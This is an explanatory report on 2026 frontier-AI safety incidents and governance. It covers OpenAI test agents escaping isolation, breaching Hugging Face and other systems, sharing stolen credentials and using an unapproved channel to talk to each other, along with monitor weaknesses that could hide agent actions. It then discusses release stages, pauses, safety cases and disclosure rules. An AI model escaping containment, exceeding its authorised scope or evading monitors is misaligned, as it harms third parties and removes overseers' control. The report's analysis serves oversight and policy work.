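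The 30-hour margin is hard to reconcile with the full timeline. Agents first reached the internet after the repairs at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first data left Hugging Face. A warning 30 minutes later would have given far more than 30 hours' notice, so OpenAI probably counted from a later escape, perhaps one on the night of 9 July. If so, the replayed monitors may have missed the earlier access or rated it less serious.

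How much the warning would have helped would have depended on how staff responded. On 19 July, they stopped the test about five and a half hours after an alert. At that speed, a warning 30 hours ahead would have left more than 24 hours to spare. If they had reacted as they did on 27 June, the warning would have made no difference. OpenAI has therefore changed the rule for its most serious alerts. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

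Even a response within minutes leaves little time to stop an attack that has already begun. The agents shared stolen Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after they first extracted data. If a monitor had flagged the theft after 15 minutes and a person had started investigating three minutes later, that person would have had eight minutes to understand the alert and cut off the agents. The replay result is more encouraging because the alert came when the agents escaped, before they had reached their target.

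### Whether the loop limited the harm

People who think the loop worked can point out that none of these failures is known to have caused catastrophic harm, and that OpenAI changed its methods after each of the three main cases. Ordinary users were also better protected than Hugging Face was. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the hacking test's activity as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product reduced their attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. On this view, the company found a serious problem in an unreleased model and used what it learned to protect the public from later ones.

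The other reading is that OpenAI did little to keep the harm limited. Hugging Face's skilled security staff ended the intrusion with the help of AI, which let them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had to switch to a model on their own computers when commercial models refused to examine the attack. Few hospitals could have done the same. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

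The agents' aims also mattered. They were trying to pass a test, so most of what they took was useful for that, and they had no reason to destroy Hugging Face's data or demand money. Many of them also stopped working early on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a larger attack for longer.

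OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert of 19 July, and its staff found the Hugging Face credentials the next day. They would probably have discovered the breach at about the same time even if Hugging Face had disclosed nothing. But by then the intrusion had been over for a week, and OpenAI had needed outsiders to stop it.

For GPT-4o, the loop worked roughly as its supporters describe, since real use revealed a fault and the company corrected it within days. It also seems to have worked for the long-running model, apart from the public post. At Hugging Face, it failed while people could still have prevented the breach, and worked afterwards. That delay is acceptable only because the systems could still be repaired.

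OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees but warns that it might be the last one people get. The next model may be better at hiding such an attack, or may attack a target that cannot recover. Nobody can infer from the events of July how likely this is, but staff could already see the signals in May and June, and these were not enough to prevent the breach.

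### The incidents that nobody counts

These cases cannot show how often AI systems fail, because an incident enters the record only if someone notices it, recognises it as a failure and makes it public. If $N$ incidents occur, people notice a share $d$ of them, and companies or outsiders disclose a share $c$ of those they notice, the expected number on the public record is

$$N_{\text{public}} = N \times d \times c.$$

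If ten incidents are public, the total could be 20 or 1,000, depending on what share became public. A rise from ten to 20 public incidents could come from more failures, better monitoring or greater openness. OpenAI's new monitors should increase $d$, so its number of known incidents may rise even if its models become safer.

The share of incidents that companies disclose is also uncertain. According to a Reuters story carried by The Standard (2026), OpenAI released six reports of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026 and said they were neither a full account nor a measure of how often such behaviour occurs. Reuters had earlier revealed that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged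 some other cases, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

Selection also makes response times look shorter than they are. Suppose a company has 20 failures in one month, and people discover ten after two days and the other ten after a year. A list drawn up three months later would contain only the first ten, and their average detection time would be two days, while the average for all 20 is about six months. The 15-minute detection in September has the same limitation, because a failure that the monitors missed would have no detection time.

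Investigators can reduce the problem by searching old records for failures that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI did this after July and found that agents had left the first file on its internal service on 20 April, more than a month before a team noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to have enough access to training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. Such a search depends on how complete the records are. Wijk and colleagues found that their data was missing a small part of the communication and activity connected with the attack.

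Comparing two separate lists of incidents can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose a company's monitors find 20 incidents, outsiders find ten, and four appear on both lists. The outsiders' list suggests that the monitors catch about four incidents in ten, so the true total is about

$$\frac{20 \times 10}{4} = 50.$$

The two lists contain 26 different incidents, so an estimated total of 50 leaves about 24 that nobody has found. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than others to appear on the second. That assumption is doubtful for AI failures, because everyone notices noisy attacks more easily than quiet ones. The four shared cases would then be mostly noisy attacks, and the true total would be higher than 50.

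## Release decisions: limited access, pauses and steps that cannot be taken back

Developers discover only some of their models' failures, and often late, so it matters whether they can still withdraw a model when they find one. That depends on who has the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees and use by outsiders. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The outsiders can range from a few trusted testers to anyone who downloads the model file, so the table splits that stage into three.

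### What each step can teach and undo

| Step | What the developer can learn | What it can still withdraw | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | Abilities, and behaviour on tasks that testers invent | The model and all its work | Nothing, if the isolation holds |
| Internal use | Behaviour on long, real tasks with real tools | Employees' access, within minutes | Leaked data, and hidden faults in code or in later models |
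| Selected users | What experts can do with the model, in attack or defence | Accounts, features or the whole model | What those users have learned or copied |
| General access through the developer's servers | How millions of people use it, and some of its rarer faults | Accounts, features or the whole model | Harm already done, and answers already given |
| Published weights | Whatever outsiders find and choose to report | Nothing | Every copy |

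The isolation failed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet. It also has teams of its strongest models test the containment by trying to get online or to contact agents they should be separated from. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In July it needed days to find every running copy of its research model. The new control still depends on someone giving the order, which nobody did in time in May or June.

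A model in internal use has far more opportunities to do damage because employees can let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI says it then relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. The company learns things that no invented task would reveal, and it can revoke access quickly. But checking everything the model wrote while it had access could take months.

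Selected users are usually too few to reveal rare faults. When a model has strong hacking abilities, the main benefit of giving them access is that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. In the autumn, for example, OpenAI's own agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much popular web software. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but its maintainers had not released a new version because nobody knew the bug was dangerous. They have now released one, but the early discovery does little for users who have not installed it.

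### Corrections after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways to restrict a model that people are already using. A developer can block particular users, limit how many answers the model gives per hour, filter its answers or remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. The milder options matter because a company will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on.

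They illustrate this with an invented company that lets customers send more requests per hour. The old limit had forced autonomous agents to stop after a few minutes, so the change suddenly makes such agents practical. Journalists then discover that political operatives are using them to destabilise a small country, and other agents turn out to be stealing secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. Several months later, after finding the culprits and adding more tracking, it lifts the limit again.

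This capability jump happens without a new model, and the company can reverse it within hours of deciding to. But the company learns of the problem from the press. The limit works only because the harm builds up over time, and it does not bring back secrets already stolen.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that companies prepare in advance by choosing the triggers and who has authority to act, writing the right to impose sudden restrictions into customers' contracts, and arranging substitutes for customers who would lose an essential service. This preparation mostly speeds up the decision, which was the slowest part of OpenAI's response in June. Companies would still face commercial pressure to keep a model available, because withdrawing it may lose them customers to a company that doesn't withdraw its own.

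### Published weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need an account that the developer could block. They can run the model as often as their hardware allows, leave out any filter that came with it, and train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A licence that forbids these uses does not prevent them. The developer can delete only its own copy of the model, and a corrected version helps only the people who choose to switch to it.

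When a partner company holds a copy of the weights, the developer faces a smaller version of the same problem, because it needs the partner's cooperation to withdraw the model.

Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face needed a model on its own computers when commercial models refused to examine the July attack. Researchers can study an open model in ways that are impossible when it runs only on a company's servers, and nobody can take it away from people who depend on it. These are good reasons to publish many models, but a developer cannot treat publication as a trial, because it cannot withdraw the weights afterwards. It therefore needs evidence before publication that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone removed its safeguards.

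Other companies' open models limit what restricted access can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a developer gives a dangerous ability only to selected users, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability about four months later. That is long enough to repair many known software flaws, but not to replace a country's old hospital computer systems, and it leaves no margin for a safeguard that takes four months to build. The estimate is for general ability, so a particular skill such as hacking could spread sooner or later. Developers could give defenders a few more weeks by warning them while a model is still in internal use.

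### The decisions of 2026 and their triggers

Developers held back models or stopped training several times in 2026. The table shows whether a forecast, a test or an incident led to each decision.

| Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts the release of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Test |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays a larger run (August) | Incident and tests, and partly a forecast |
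| Anthropic pauses some cyber evaluations and riskier training (summer) | Apparently incidents |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities (September) | Test |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days (from 20 September) | Incident |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Test |
| Anthropic delays pre-training of new models by six weeks (reported by December) | Not an incident, according to Anthropic |

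The two restricted releases followed evidence of strong hacking ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without offering it to the general public. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. One model can be at two stages of release at once, but this protects the public only as long as the public version keeps refusing those requests.

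OpenAI's August pause had several causes. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links it to both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as citing signals from "upcoming model progress", which is the closest any of these decisions came to being based on a forecast. He also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which Mowshowitz thinks may have been the main reason for the pause. OpenAI restarted its larger training run on 28 August.

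The September pause had a clearer cause. The model had used a configuration error to get online, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their environments, repaired the flaws the agents found, and blocked internet access during training. The pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days. That was enough time to repair the containment, but probably not to change what the models tried to do, which had been one of the stated concerns in August.

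OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Reuters reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November account, OpenAI says it holds back models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Of all the decisions, this one placed the least burden on outsiders, because the company learned of the problem before the public had the model.

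In the summer, after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The reason for its six-week delay is less clear. When OpenAI argued late in the year for common safety standards, Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents. The reason could have been a test result, a forecast or something else.

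Tests led to all three release restrictions, while incidents contributed to most of the training pauses. No decision is known to have been based on a forecast alone. OpenAI told Axios that its models had advanced faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

These pauses were also short. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks. A pause of this length is useful if the company already knows what to fix, but it leaves little time for research on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

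### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, one below Critical. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this rule would let the company resume development once it had defined what counts as adequate, even if it had not yet shown that its safeguards meet that standard. But another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

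OpenAI's framework does not leave the worst risks to trial and error, at least on paper. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that although past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards even if they have never happened. The framework also uses irreversibility to decide which dangers to track, since a harm qualifies only if people would feel it immediately or could not feasibly remedy it.

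Critics question how much the rules bind the company. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the High standard is so vague that nobody can say what level of assurance would be enough. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This would let the company relax its requirements when competition made caution hardest to maintain.

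In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This rule is sensible when capabilities jump, since developers may not have a good test by the time they need one. OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. If it does this well, a new tool or a longer running time could trigger a reassessment before anything goes wrong.

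In August 2026 OpenAI began to revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses. A competitor that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power for training instead.

### Safety cases

The largest change so far concerns training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A full safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for frontier training because each new level of ability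 brings complexity that is hard to analyse. The company resumed its own training three days after publishing the paper. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

A safety case moves the burden of proof to the people who want to continue. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff would have had to explain why the risk was acceptable, given the agents' behaviour, before letting the test continue.

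A release decision still depends on the quality of the safety argument. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. OpenAI can no longer use the first argument for Astra and hacking, because it has rated the model Critical. It also says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research. Its case therefore depends largely on controls. In October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in those controls that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

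OpenAI plans more outside checks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This could expose a faulty safety case before it leads to a failure, but preventing the failure may require OpenAI to stop a very expensive run because of what METR finds.

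### Anthropic's dropped pledge and the pressure from rivals

Anthropic had gone further than most companies by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

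Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. As in the release-or-wait example, this argument is strongest when the rival's model would be just as dangerous and arrive almost as soon. It is weaker when a pause would give everyone time to learn of a new danger.

The obvious criticism is that each company can cite the others to justify weaker standards. In December 2025, two months before Anthropic's change, Stelling, Murray and colleagues warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. They scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion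 would have scored 54%, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall.

In their assessment, most companies scored close to zero for commitments to identify risks they had not already thought of. The companies' frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set out no process for detecting new threats. A company that discovers an unfamiliar failure during deployment therefore has no agreed way to add it to its risk model. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework does list monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, but it does not say how quickly a new finding must change them.

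Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises rather than their actions, and the events of 2026 show that the two can differ in either direction. Anthropic gave up its pledge in February but still paused some of its work in the summer. OpenAI had promised to stop at the Critical level, but its longest known halt to training followed an escape from isolation, and it could have responded to that under any policy.

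OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a limit. They leave open who would enforce this requirement. They suggest setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A better reasoning method could therefore take a model past a limit unnoticed unless other tests detected the improvement.

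### How quickly a warning reaches other developers

Lessons that one company keeps to itself do not protect people from other companies' models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no common standard for disclosing misalignment. OpenAI announced its own standard, along with six cases, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026.

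ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any OpenAI employee can now report a suspected case, but technical staff decide whether it becomes public. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations. The company may publish a case before it has explained or corrected the behaviour. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

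These targets are a large improvement. Twelve business days is 16 to 18 calendar days. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered one of the six cases on 9 August, another on 9 July and others on 25 May, so the public heard of them after 38, 69 and 114 days. The earliest behaviour occurred in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

Governments have set deadlines as well:

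| Rule | Time allowed after the developer learns of the incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities |
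| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | 72 hours | State authorities |

A company that learns of a failure within two or three weeks may have time to act on it. The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed about every seven weeks, so even the 12-day target would typically leave a rival about a month before the lead changes again. In that time, the rival could look for the same behaviour, block a network route or add a test. It could not develop a safeguard that takes four months, but it could delay its release.

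None of the deadlines would help a rival whose agents were already attacking someone, since the July attack spread across Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. The shortest deadline is 24 hours, and it applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The larger weakness is that every reporting deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI found the breach in August, while searching 50 petabytes of old data. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. A strict deadline would have cut some weeks from the delay after OpenAI found the breach, but none of the two months before that. OpenAI now promises to alert affected organisations as soon as it is confident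 that an incident has occurred, but it has not committed to a fixed deadline. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, says some governments want a thorough analysis first and others want to be told immediately. A short first notice followed by a full report would serve both.

The legal duties also cover few near misses, which are the failures that developers could learn from most safely. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. The European code has a similar gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm. The incident in which agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki fits neither category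 well. Yet OpenAI's staff saw the same kind of behavior before the Hugging Face breach, when agents found an unapproved place to write to one another.

Compulsory reports go to an authority, not to other developers. California will publish only anonymous summaries once a year, and by then several new leading models may be in use. For now, rivals depend mostly on voluntary disclosure, so the company that failed decides what to tell them. Fines do little to change this. California can charge up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks say only that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing, and it is hard to prove that a company has broken such a promise.
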